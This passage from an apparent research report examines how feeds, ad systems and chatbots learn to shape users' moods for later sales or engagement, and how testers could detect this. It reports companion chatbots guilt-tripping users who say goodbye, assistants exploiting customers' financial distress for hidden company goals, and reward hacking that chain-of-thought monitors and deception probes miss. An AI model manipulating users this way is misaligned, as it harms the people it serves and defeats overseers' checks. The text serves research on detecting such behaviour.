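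To test mood and sales together, researchers would have to let a learner choose what people see before an offer, score it on purchases, and measure mood in between. They would also need a second learner trained in the same way but without credit for purchases that follow a change in mood. The main obstacle is the number of people required. Dezfouli and colleagues could detect their effects with 139 to 209 people per test because each person made many choices and the adversary had strong control over what they experienced. Purchases are rare, and the advertising experiments suggest that mood changes responses only slightly, so each group might need about 154,000 people, as in the insurance example with the smaller rise in sales. Companies that run feeds and shops have that many customers every day and already optimize what those customers see.

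## What deployed feeds, ads and chatbots optimize

A company's optimizer can learn to change users' state only if it is scored on what people do later and controls what they see before then. Companies seldom publish enough to check both conditions, but Google did for its search ads. It had measured a slow change in its users and used that measurement to decide which ads to show.

### Google's measurement of ad blindness

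People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. Google's researchers call these changes ads blindness and sightedness. An ordinary A/B test measures them badly because adding ads to a page also raises clicks immediately, by giving people more to click on. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that this immediate effect also changes with the seasons and with other updates to the system. Even a small change in it can hide the slower change in users.

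These invented click rates show the problem:

| Clicks per 100 searches | Page with two ads | Page with four ads |
|---|---|---|
| Users accustomed to two ads | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Users accustomed to four ads | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Suppose everyone is used to two ads. In a short test, four ads get 8.0 clicks and two get 6.0, so the company switches to four. Some months later, users have learned to ignore more of the ads, and the four ads get 5.6 clicks.

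Hohnhold and colleagues use a "post-period" to isolate what users learned. They show two groups different pages for several months, then show both the same page. This removes the immediate effect of the different pages, so any remaining difference, here between 6.0 and 4.2, comes from what the groups saw before. They also compare the groups in a similar way before the test to check that they started out alike.

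The post-period gives no results until the test is over. To get results sooner, the researchers also draw a new group of ordinary users each day. Both groups see the same page with four ads, but the long-term group has had four ads for months and the new group has them for that day only. The gap between 5.6 and 8.0 measures how much the long-term group has learned so far.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. Each time, users' average willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at roughly the same rate. They report that the quality of earlier ads drove these shifts, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. Each long study took about three months, so they built models that predict the slow effect from measures available in a short test.

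Google then added these predictions to the criteria it optimizes. In 2011 it began counting the long-term effect of showing each ad when it ranked ads, which gave more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. Over two years it also cut the number of ads on its phone search pages by about half. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this was good for both users and the business.

Google chose its ads partly for their effect on people's later willingness to click, and it earns money from those clicks, so this is state shaping. Most users would probably welcome it. The longer horizon led to fewer and better ads because poor ads made people less likely to click later. Choosing ads by the same measurements would favour ads that made people dependent or worried if that raised revenue.

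LinkedIn has also studied this trade-off. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on how the amount of advertising in members' feeds affects their behaviour over time.

### Facebook's test of emotional posts

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether the emotional tone of a feed affects what people write. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that the experiment covered 689,003 people and lasted a week. Facebook left out some friends' posts containing a positive word from one group's feeds, and some containing a negative word from another's. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

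The researchers counted emotional words in what people then wrote themselves:

| Posts reduced in the feed | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The largest of these changes amounts to one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. The paper gives the smallest as 0.001 standard deviations, but this looks like a misprint, because the reported test statistic implies about 0.01. Nobody would notice an effect of 0.02 standard deviations in a single person. An A/B test could reliably detect it with about 39,000 people per group, and Facebook had about 155,000 per group.

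Word counts measure mood only indirectly, because someone whose friends post cheerful news may use cheerful words without feeling happier. Kramer and colleagues reply that copying friends' words can't explain why people used more positive words after seeing fewer negative posts, but that effect was among the weakest they found. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the choice of posts can change mood slightly, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

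People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when their feeds contained fewer positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when their feeds contained fewer negative ones. This effect may matter more for optimization than the change in tone, because a social network can easily count how much people post. A feed scored on that count would favour emotional posts, especially positive ones. Emotional posts may simply give people more to write about, so the effect may not depend on mood.

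The researchers fixed the rule for leaving out posts in advance, so no system learned during the week. But they describe the experiment as one of the tests Facebook uses to develop its ranking, and such tests can serve as an outer loop. Verma, the journal's editor, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent, although as a private company it was not obliged to apply the US government's rules on human research.

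### Chatbots tuned to keep people talking

Published accounts of reinforcement learning in feeds mostly describe short horizons, such as the few hours over which the older YouTube recommender counted reward.

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, has described how it tuned them for engagement. In the system that Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested, the chatbot drafts four replies to each message. A second model, trained on the app's logs, predicts how the user will react to each draft, and the app sends the one with the best score. The researchers compared three versions of the second model with a chatbot that had none, using new users over 30 days:

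| What the second model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so a company choosing by conversation length would have picked the worst version for retention.

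The second model's horizon was only a message or two, and the method never changed the chatbot. A reply got no credit for bringing someone back the next day, but one that left the user curious would have scored well because curious people keep writing. Irvine and colleagues measured retention only afterwards, although they note that companies often aim to optimize it. If Chai kept whichever version retained the most users, that selection was an outer loop with a horizon of 30 days.

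That work used a small model that is now old. In promotional text from 2025, CHAI says that training on users' preferences increased 30-day retention, but marketing copy is weak evidence about how a system works.

Larger developers might optimize for retention without training on it. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that this will happen if they use A/B tests to decide which updates to release. Its author counted five announced updates affecting ChatGPT in October 2025, and 92 changes that month to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The number of updates may matter because Krueger and colleagues found that their experiments revealed hidden incentives most often when they selected frequently among many learners. But these counts don't show how many updates the companies tested on users, or which metric they used to judge the tests.

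### Companion apps and goodbyes

People often tell a companion chatbot that they are leaving, which gives it a chance to change their minds. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a scripted goodbye. They classed a response as emotionally manipulative if, for example, it tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving or ignored the goodbye.

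| App | Manipulative responses |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average without Flourish, a wellness app, was 37.4%.

Some chatbot replies to a goodbye keep people talking longer. In an experiment with 1,161 people, each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. People stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages after a plain farewell. Curiosity accounted for part of the increase, but enjoyment did not. In a second experiment, this reply worked just as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

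The response makes the user curious, so the user sends another message. A model like Chai's would reward this almost immediately, so an optimizer could learn the tactic even with a very short horizon.

Optimizing over a longer horizon might not remove a chatbot's attempts to keep users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people an imaginary exchange and asked whether it would make them stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, answers averaged 45.6 after a neutral farewell, 73.8 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and refused to let go, and 43.0 when it said it had one more thing to say. If these answers predict what people do, an optimizer that counted lost users would learn to avoid the arm-grabbing but keep the "one more thing" message.

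The experiments show that these tactics work, but not why the apps use them. Training that rewards continued conversation would favour them. The instructions that define a character could also produce them, and on Character.ai users create the characters. Or a chatbot trained on fiction might imitate characters who beg each other to stay. Irvine and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull.

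The differences between apps don't settle the question. Two years earlier, Chai had described rewarding continued conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics, though it may have changed its methods since. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such responses, but it differs from the others in its purpose and business model. De Freitas and colleagues infer from the short conversations that manipulation is part of the apps' default behaviour. A default can come from training or from instructions, and only the companies can compare a model before and after training with the same instructions.

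### Advertising in ChatGPT

Microsoft already had ads in its Copilot chatbot by 2024, as Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) describes. OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would start testing them in ChatGPT. In a letter to the company six days later, the US senator Edward Markey (2026) summarized its commitments:

- Ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. They will appear below the answers, with clear labels.
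- Users can turn off personalized advertising.
- People who say they are under 18, or whom the system predicts to be, will see no ads.
- No ads will appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.

The promise about answers matters most for state shaping. In the bookshop experiment, a chatbot that did the selling itself had far more influence than one that only showed sponsored books first. If OpenAI never scores ChatGPT's answers on advertising results, it can't learn through training to write answers that prepare people for the next ad.

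Even if OpenAI keeps its promise and no ad ever influences an answer, it could still gradually select for advertising revenue. People who use ChatGPT more will probably see more ads, so choosing between versions of the chatbot by how much people use them would also favor versions that bring in more ad revenue.

Markey also pointed out that the announcement didn't rule out using a conversation about a personal crisis to choose later ads, even if no ads appeared during the conversation itself. That would be targeting, because the ad system would be exploiting distress it hadn't caused. He asked whether any commercial agreement would affect how OpenAI trains ChatGPT.

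*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, Brookings Institution, October 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT. Outside research like this can uncover targeting if some people see more ads than others, or different ones, but it can't show what score the ad system learns from or whether OpenAI considers revenue when it chooses a new version of the chatbot.

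### What Microsoft's ad agent is rewarded for

Microsoft has published much more about the system that now selects ads in Copilot. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main models. The first decides whether the conversation is suitable for ads. If it is, the second works out what the user might want to buy, searches for ads and picks three. Microsoft trained both with reinforcement learning.

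For the first model, the researchers collected 30,000 conversations that people had labeled by whether an ad would help. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with the human label. It loses 1 point for missing a suitable moment and 2 for showing ads at an unsuitable one. The second penalty is larger because an unwelcome ad can damage trust. In one example, a user asks which shade of concealer suits her. The trained model shows no ads, since she wants advice that the chatbot can give directly.

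The second model receives a higher reward when more of its three ads are relevant to the conversation and when the ads differ from one another. A separate model, trained on human labels, classifies ads as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers also use these classifications to train one of the search tools to rank relevant ads above irrelevant ones.

None of these rewards counts revenue or anything the user does after seeing the ads, such as clicking or buying. The horizon is a single set of three ads. The ad system takes the chatbot's answer as an input but doesn't write it, so it can't use the answer to prepare the user. Its training therefore encourages targeting but doesn't reward shaping anyone's state.

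In a 20-day experiment in Copilot, AdsWorldEngine raised revenue per thousand views by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. Its training rewards leave out revenue, but if Microsoft uses such results to choose between future versions, the outer loop will take revenue into account. The training rewards could also change. The current scoring component concentrates on relevance and variety for the user, but Zuo and colleagues intend it to cover the interests of advertisers and publishers too.

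*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting advertisers pay to amplify the parts of a language model linked to their brand while it writes an answer. The platform would set prices to maximize its revenue plus a weighted estimate of the answer's quality. The same system would then control both what people read about a product and how strongly the answer promoted it.

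*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates answering from advertising. A chatbot first writes an answer without ads, and an auction then inserts ready-made ads between its passages. The platform can check the ads beforehand and label them. But advertising can still influence the answer if both parts of the system share a score. An answer that mentions hotels creates a good place for a hotel ad, so a chatbot rewarded for advertising revenue could raise its score by mentioning hotels.

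### What outsiders cannot see

| System | What the optimizer counts | Horizon | Control over what comes before the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search ads | Includes later willingness to click | Months | Yes, through earlier ads |
| Chai's 2023 chatbot | Further messages and no request for a different reply | One or two messages | Yes, through earlier replies |
| Ads in Copilot | Relevance and variety | One set of ads | No |
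| Ads in ChatGPT | Not stated in the January commitments | Not stated | OpenAI says ads don't influence answers |
| Companion apps' responses to goodbyes | Not known from the audit | Not known | Yes, through the conversation |

Outsiders can collect the ads and replies that people receive, and sometimes read the code that ranks a feed. They generally can't see which metric a company used to choose between two versions, how many versions it tried or what instructions a chatbot had. Even X's published ranking code doesn't show which tests led the company to adopt it.

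This makes it hard to rule out state shaping from a description of the training alone. Of these systems, AdsWorldEngine has the most fully documented rewards, but the paper doesn't explain how Microsoft will choose the system's successor. Google's account does cover decisions made outside training, but the company's own staff wrote it more than ten years ago.

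## How state shaping could be detected

Showing that a system changed a person's state takes different evidence from showing that it learned to act that way because of the change. A company can run an experiment on readers to find out whether its app changes their moods. To find out why the app learned to do so, the company usually has to retrain it under different conditions.

### Holding out some readers

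A randomized holdout is a randomly chosen group of users for whom the company switches off the system it wants to test. In the reading app, human editors could choose the articles for 1% of readers while the app keeps choosing them for everyone else. Both groups then get the same insurance offer. Just before the offer, the app shows some readers a question about how anxious they feel.

The timing of the anxiety question matters, because buying insurance may relieve the anxiety that led to the purchase. Being asked may also change how a reader feels or what she buys, so the app should leave some readers in each group unasked and check that they buy at the same rate as the others in their group. If the company suspects a slow change, such as a growing habit of worrying, it has to keep the same readers in the holdout for months, as Google did in its long studies of ad blindness.

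Suppose the garden article leaves 20% of its readers anxious and the storm article leaves 60% anxious. About 23 readers per article would be enough to detect this difference, compared with about 1,860 for the difference in sales. Testing the whole app takes more readers. If the editors show the storm article 10% of the time and the app shows it 30% of the time, 24% of the holdout group and 32% of the other readers will be anxious, a difference that takes about 490 readers per group to detect. Even a small company could therefore learn whether its app makes people anxious.

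### How much of the effect passes through mood

The holdout doesn't show whether the anxiety sold any insurance. Mediation analysis tries to answer this by dividing the article's effect on sales into a part that passes through mood and a part that doesn't. In the original example, all the extra sales came from worry. Suppose instead that the storm article also tells readers what repairs cost, which persuades some of them to buy whatever their mood:

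| | Garden article | Storm article |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readers who are anxious | 20% | 60% |
| Purchase rate among anxious readers | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Purchase rate among other readers | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Purchase rate overall | 4.0% | 6.0% |

After either article, anxious readers buy 3 percentage points more often than other readers. The storm article raises the share of anxious readers by 40 points, so 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points of the 2-point rise in sales come from the change in mood. The other 0.8 points are the difference in sales between the articles among readers in the same mood.

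Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define these two parts for a single person. Let M(1) be her mood after the storm article and M(0) her mood after the garden article. Y(t, m) is whether she buys after article t in mood m. For a reader of article t, the mediated effect is

Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

Only one of these terms is observable. Nobody can see what a reader of the storm article would have bought in the mood that the garden article would have given her. The analysis fills this gap with data from other readers, which works only under an assumption called sequential ignorability. It has two parts:

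- Readers of the two articles don't differ in any other relevant way. Assigning the articles at random ensures this.
- Among readers of the same article with the same recorded background, those who became anxious are no more inclined to buy, for other reasons, than those who didn't.

Imai and colleagues point out that even a randomized experiment can't test the whole assumption directly. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) explains that randomizing the articles doesn't make the second part true, because the readers' moods are still not random.

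A hidden common cause of mood and buying can therefore make mood appear to affect buying when it doesn't. Suppose anxiety has no effect on buying, but 30% of readers live in areas that flood. These readers worry more easily and are 10 percentage points more likely to buy, whichever article they read. Suppose also that readers from flood areas make up 54% of the anxious readers and 24% of the rest after the garden article, and 42% and 12% after the storm article. Anxious readers are then 3 points more likely to buy than the rest after either article, and every figure in the table stays the same. The analysis would still attribute 1.2 points to mood, although the true figure is zero.

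Recording where readers live would solve this problem, but not one caused by temperament or a recent burglary. A hidden cause can also make an effect look too small. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a free speech issue or as a threat to public order. The public-order version made students care more about order, which may have made them less tolerant of the rally. But conservative students may already care more about order, and some may also have more sympathy for the Klan. Their politics could then hide part of the effect.

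Some common causes of worry and buying come from the article itself. It might tell readers that their current policy doesn't cover storms, which would worry them and also give them a reason to buy. Recording who learned this doesn't solve the problem, because Imai and colleagues' method allows adjustment only for things settled before the reader saw the article.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) requires the analyst to judge how unevenly the hidden cause is spread across moods and how much it affects the outcome. In the flood example, a 30-point gap between anxious readers and the rest, multiplied by a 10-point effect on buying, would account for the whole 3 points. If the strongest predictor of buying in the app's records makes only a 2-point difference, a hidden trait with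 a 10-point effect is less plausible.

An experiment that changes readers' moods separately from the article would give better evidence. Murry and colleagues did this with 60 neutral sentences, and the app could show similar text to a random half of readers between the article and the offer. If mood accounts for 1.2 points of the effect, the gap in sales between the two articles should shrink from 2 points to 0.8 among those readers. In the flood example, the gap should stay at 2 points. The test would need about 9,800 readers in each of four groups, and the neutral text would have to calm readers without making them forget what repairs cost.

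### Training again with the link removed

Even a reliable figure of 1.2 points wouldn't show why the app chooses the storm article. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the missing comparison. Let π be the policy a recommender has learned, and π′ the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. The recommender exploits user tampering if there is at least one state s in which

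π(s) ≠ π′(s)

For the app, removing the link means that 20% of readers are anxious after either article. The storm article then sells insurance to 4.8% of its readers, because it still tells them what repairs cost. With γ = 1, the scores are:

| | Garden article | Storm article |
|---|---|---|
| Article affects mood | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Article doesn't affect mood | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best choice changes, so the app chose the storm article because of its effect on mood. But suppose only 0.8 points of the rise in sales, or 40%, came through mood, and the other 1.2 came from the information about repairs. Without the link, the storm article would score 0.51 and still be the best choice, so its effect on mood would not be needed to explain why the app chose it. A large mediated effect therefore does not prove state shaping.

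These scores describe the best policy, but the definition compares the policies that training produces, which vary by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans saw small differences each time they retrained their recommender. Two training runs of a large neural network will almost certainly produce policies that differ somewhere, so a tester who took the definition literally would find tampering nearly everywhere. It would be safer to train several copies with the link and several without, then check whether copies from different sets differ more than copies from the same set.

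Yan and Hewitt (2026) made this kind of comparison for reward hacking in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained copies of the same language model on the same tasks, some with a correct reward and some with a flawed one. In a coding task, the flawed reward was given only for programs that passed some tests and failed others. gpt-oss-20b wrote such programs 67% of the time after training on the flawed reward and 15% of the time after training on the correct one. The flawed reward therefore accounted for about 78% of the behaviour ((0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67). A tester could do the same calculation for storm articles, using copies of the app trained with and without the link through mood.

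Testers can't cut that link for real readers, so they need a substitute. The simplest is to retrain the system with a shorter horizon. With γ = 0, the app chooses the garden article. But a shorter horizon removes every delayed benefit, including sales to readers who learned about repair costs. In the case where mood carries only 0.8 points, the app would abandon the storm article at γ = 0 but keep it if only the link through mood were removed. A change in behaviour is therefore a reason to investigate further. If the behaviour stays the same, immediate rewards are probably enough to explain it, provided the retrained system is myopic. Unit tests by Krueger and colleagues showed that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee this.

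A simulator allows a more precise test. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes simulated users with slow-changing traits, such as values, and short-lived states, such as mood. The assistant's replies can alter these, and the changes carry over into later turns. A tester could train one assistant with this simulator and another with a copy in which mood still varies but the assistant can't affect it. If only the first assistant learned to flatter users before a request for a rating, the likely reason would be flattery's effect on mood. Because the moods are simulated, the result would show what assistants learn from real users only if those users behave like the simulated ones.

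When retraining is too expensive, a tester can look for an early action that lowers the score now and raises it later only through its effect on the user's state. The polarizing recommender and the profit-seeking adversary in the trust game both took such actions, and showing the storm article likewise reduces clicks now but increases sales later.

Harmless behaviour can look like state shaping. A recommender may show a poorly matched post to find out what someone likes, and a chatbot may ask a clarifying question. These actions help the system because it learns more, even if the user doesn't change. A tester could tell the two apart by giving the system the missing information at the start. A recommender that was only exploring should then stop showing poorly matched posts, while one that was polarizing people could start doing so sooner.

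Shaping doesn't always leave this trace. If the storm article got as many clicks as the garden article, the app would lose no clicks by showing it, and the records would look like those of ordinary good recommendations.

### Matched messages to chatbots

A tester can change what a chatbot knows about a user's state by changing one sentence. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, used this to find out whether customer-service assistants exploit people's weaknesses. They tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher, and collected 619,600 replies:

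1. They asked each model 20 times which of two options it would choose, and kept the decision if the model clearly preferred one.
2. They made the other option the company's goal and put it in the assistant's instructions, which customers can't see.
3. They wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence. One customer says that money is extremely tight, for instance, and the other says that money is not an issue.
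4. Two language models judged whether each reply pushed the company's option and whether it exploited the customer's situation, by using it as a reason or as pressure to accept.

For each kind of vulnerability, Jiang and colleagues calculated

τ = (e_goal,vulnerable − e_none,vulnerable) − (e_goal,control − e_none,control)

where e is the share of replies that exploit the customer's situation, with the company's goal or with none. Subtracting the rates without a goal removes exploitation that would have happened anyway. Subtracting the rise among control customers removes any increase that has nothing to do with vulnerability. This is a difference-in-differences, a standard method for separating an effect from a general trend.

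Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do it. These are the values of τ, in percentage points, for the nine open-source models taken together:

| What the customer discloses | Goal stated openly to the assistant | Assistant told to hide the goal | Assistant told it earns points for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
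| Financial strain | 10.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

The points instruction also told the assistant to think about what the customer believes, wants and fears, so the points themselves may not have caused the increase. Two OpenAI models behaved better than the rest. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit a customer's finances when money was tight than when it wasn't.

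Jiang and colleagues then trained small language models to distinguish replies that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. These detectors were right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message (guessing would score 50%). Larger models not trained for the task scored at most 62%. The detectors' AUROC, the chance that they score an exploitative reply higher than an ordinary one, fell from 84% to 73% on a vulnerability they hadn't seen in training.

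The detectors also made more mistakes with the customers who most needed protection, those short of money. When money was tight, the best detector missed 28.6% of the exploitative replies from open-source models, compared with 10.4% when money was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a kind reply to someone short of money mentions the same worries as an exploitative one.

Identifying where a push came from was harder still. When the assistant was told to hide the company's goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals could barely distinguish its pushes from those models make without any goal. Their AUROC was 61% for the open-source models and 53% for the others. Adding hidden goals to the training data raised the figure for the others to 84%. An outside auditor who suspects state shaping faces a similar problem, because the cause lies in the model's training and may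 not show up in a transcript.

Jiang and colleagues measured instructed targeting. In their test, the customer is already distressed or short of money, the assistant's goal comes from its instructions, and the assistant writes only one reply. A test of shaping would have to start with calm customers, continue for several turns, and record whether the assistant makes them anxious before it presents an offer. The assistant would also have to learn its goal in training, with one version getting credit for later sales and another getting none.

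The same formula could then measure shaping, with e as the share of conversations in which the assistant says something worrying before the offer. The tester would train both versions with simulated customers whose moods respond to the assistant, and again with customers whose moods don't. If credit for later sales increases worrying remarks much more with the responsive customers, the assistant probably learned to make these remarks because they change the customer's mood. The tester would need real customers, whom Jiang and colleagues didn't include, to find out whether the remarks also work on people.

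### Why manipulative language is a poor guide

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 real people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that argued for one side. In one version, the chatbot had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone.

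In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy and getting them to act. The version told to manipulate did better only at strengthening beliefs people already held about investments and at changing their minds about supplements.

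Some tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the world around them. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. They are still a reason not to treat a count of manipulative phrases as a measure of influence. A test based on such a count could flag a chatbot whose manipulation doesn't work and pass one that changes people's moods with pleasant, truthful conversation.

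The design is useful for studying shaping because it records people's beliefs before asking them to act, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, and a mediation analysis needs measurements in that order. The results varied a great deal by subject and country. The chatbot was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company therefore can't assume that a chatbot that fails to influence people about supplements will also fail to do so about insurance.

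Most standard benchmarks don't involve people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that these benchmarks can show how a model behaves but not whether it succeeds in manipulating anyone. They also argue that simulated users are useful only if they respond as real people would. In their own work, the chatbot used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Standard tests also did not detect the chatbot that Williams and colleagues had trained to talk users into risky choices. Because models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

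Asking users whether a chatbot manipulated them isn't reliable either. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 situations. Participants readily noticed false claims of authority, sexual role-play and obvious commercial motives. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal for a chatbot. Some recognised a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway because it was comforting or entertaining. A chatbot that improved a user's mood before asking for a rating would probably rely on the kind of behaviour people tend to overlook.

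### What a model's reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer might look there for a plan to change the user. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises recent work by Guan and colleagues, who found that the reasoning of most leading models is a fairly good but imperfect guide to their behaviour.

Yan and Hewitt found that reading a model's reasoning can miss its exploitation of a flawed reward, a serious weakness that matters for systems trained on human reactions. In one of their tasks, the instructions set a word limit but the reward favored exceeding it. The trained models wrote answers up to three times as long as the limit, but their reasoning was mainly about staying within it. Across three models and three tasks, a second language model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases in which the trained model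 had exploited the flawed reward.

A chatbot trained on ratings may be in the same position. It is told to help the user, but its reward depends on how the user reacts. It could learn to open with a compliment because that leads to higher ratings, while its reasoning is only about being helpful. Its instructions don't mention how a compliment affects later ratings, so nothing would prompt the model to write about that effect.

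Yan and Hewitt made the reasoning more informative by including a description of the reward in the instructions during training. They showed another language model examples of outputs with high and low rewards and had it work out what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model to score well. Training with such descriptions raised their measures of how informative the reasoning was by 0.24 or 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the examples were whole conversations, the same method might produce a description such as "the user is in a better mood before the rating", from which developers would learn of the incentive before reading any of the chatbot's reasoning.

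Other studies describe different ways that reasoning can mislead. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that models sometimes left out important influences on their answers, even when they needed to reason in writing to complete the task. Its experiments used harmless behaviours and models of up to 31 billion parameters. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) points out that reasoning can mislead even when it is a faithful record, if training has taught the model to find justifications for what it gets rewarded for.

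If a system writes a plan to make someone anxious before an offer, that is still a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that training rewarded the plan, as the case of the chatbot that wrote about bringing a user "back to therapy" showed. The absence of a plan is much weaker evidence that a system isn't shaping people's states, and most recommenders produce no written reasoning to examine.

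### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to estimate, at each turn of a conversation, whether one person was persuading the other, what tactics the persuader used, and the listener's personality. They tested the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

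In one conversation, the persuasion probe's estimate fell sharply when the listener refused to donate. It rose again when the two said goodbye, because the probe wrongly scored "Have a nice day!" as a sign of success. The probes read the activations of a small model that had taken no part in the conversation. The probes could help a tester find when a user's attitude seems to change, which would be a good time to measure it. But they can't show whether training rewarded the chatbot for causing the change.

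Probes that detect lying have become very accurate. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained a statement the model should have known was false. It then tested them on models that had been given a hidden goal in separate training. The best probe distinguished transcripts containing a model's true goal from those containing other goals with an AUROC of 99.7%. But the paper deliberately left out true but misleading statements. A sincere compliment would pass this test, and so would an accurate article about a storm, however anxious it made people.

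A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases when set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to 1%. If a company applied a probe with the same rates to 10,000 conversations, 100 of them deceptive, it would catch 57 of the 100 and raise 198 false alarms at the 2% setting, or catch 19 and raise 99 at the 1% setting.

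An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to test this by adding a vector to the activations in the direction the probe found. If this consistently changes the model's behaviour, the model probably uses the information.

If a probe can read a chatbot's estimate of how anxious the user will be after its next reply, testers can try suppressing that estimate. If the chatbot then stops making worrying remarks before an offer, it was probably using the estimate to choose them. This would be strong evidence of how the trained chatbot works, but the chatbot might have learned to use the estimate for some other purpose, such as imitating salespeople in its training text. A system can also shape moods without estimating them internally, so testers who found no estimate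 would still have to compare the system with a version trained without the link.

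## How the incentive could be removed

Training the reading app with the link through mood removed would reveal state shaping. If the app were trained that way from the start, it would also not be rewarded for worrying its readers. With real readers, developers have to approximate that result, such as by changing the horizon, how they calculate the reward or the data that each part of the system learns from.

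### Short horizons with a far-sighted judge

With γ = 0, the app chooses the garden article because the insurance sale no longer counts. The same setting would stop a tutoring program from calming a nervous pupil before a test, and a chatbot from asking a question whose benefit comes two replies later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep some of these benefits. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The learner optimizes one step at a time, but an overseer, who may be a person or another model, adds a reward for how useful each action looks for the future:

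r_MONA = r^I + r^A

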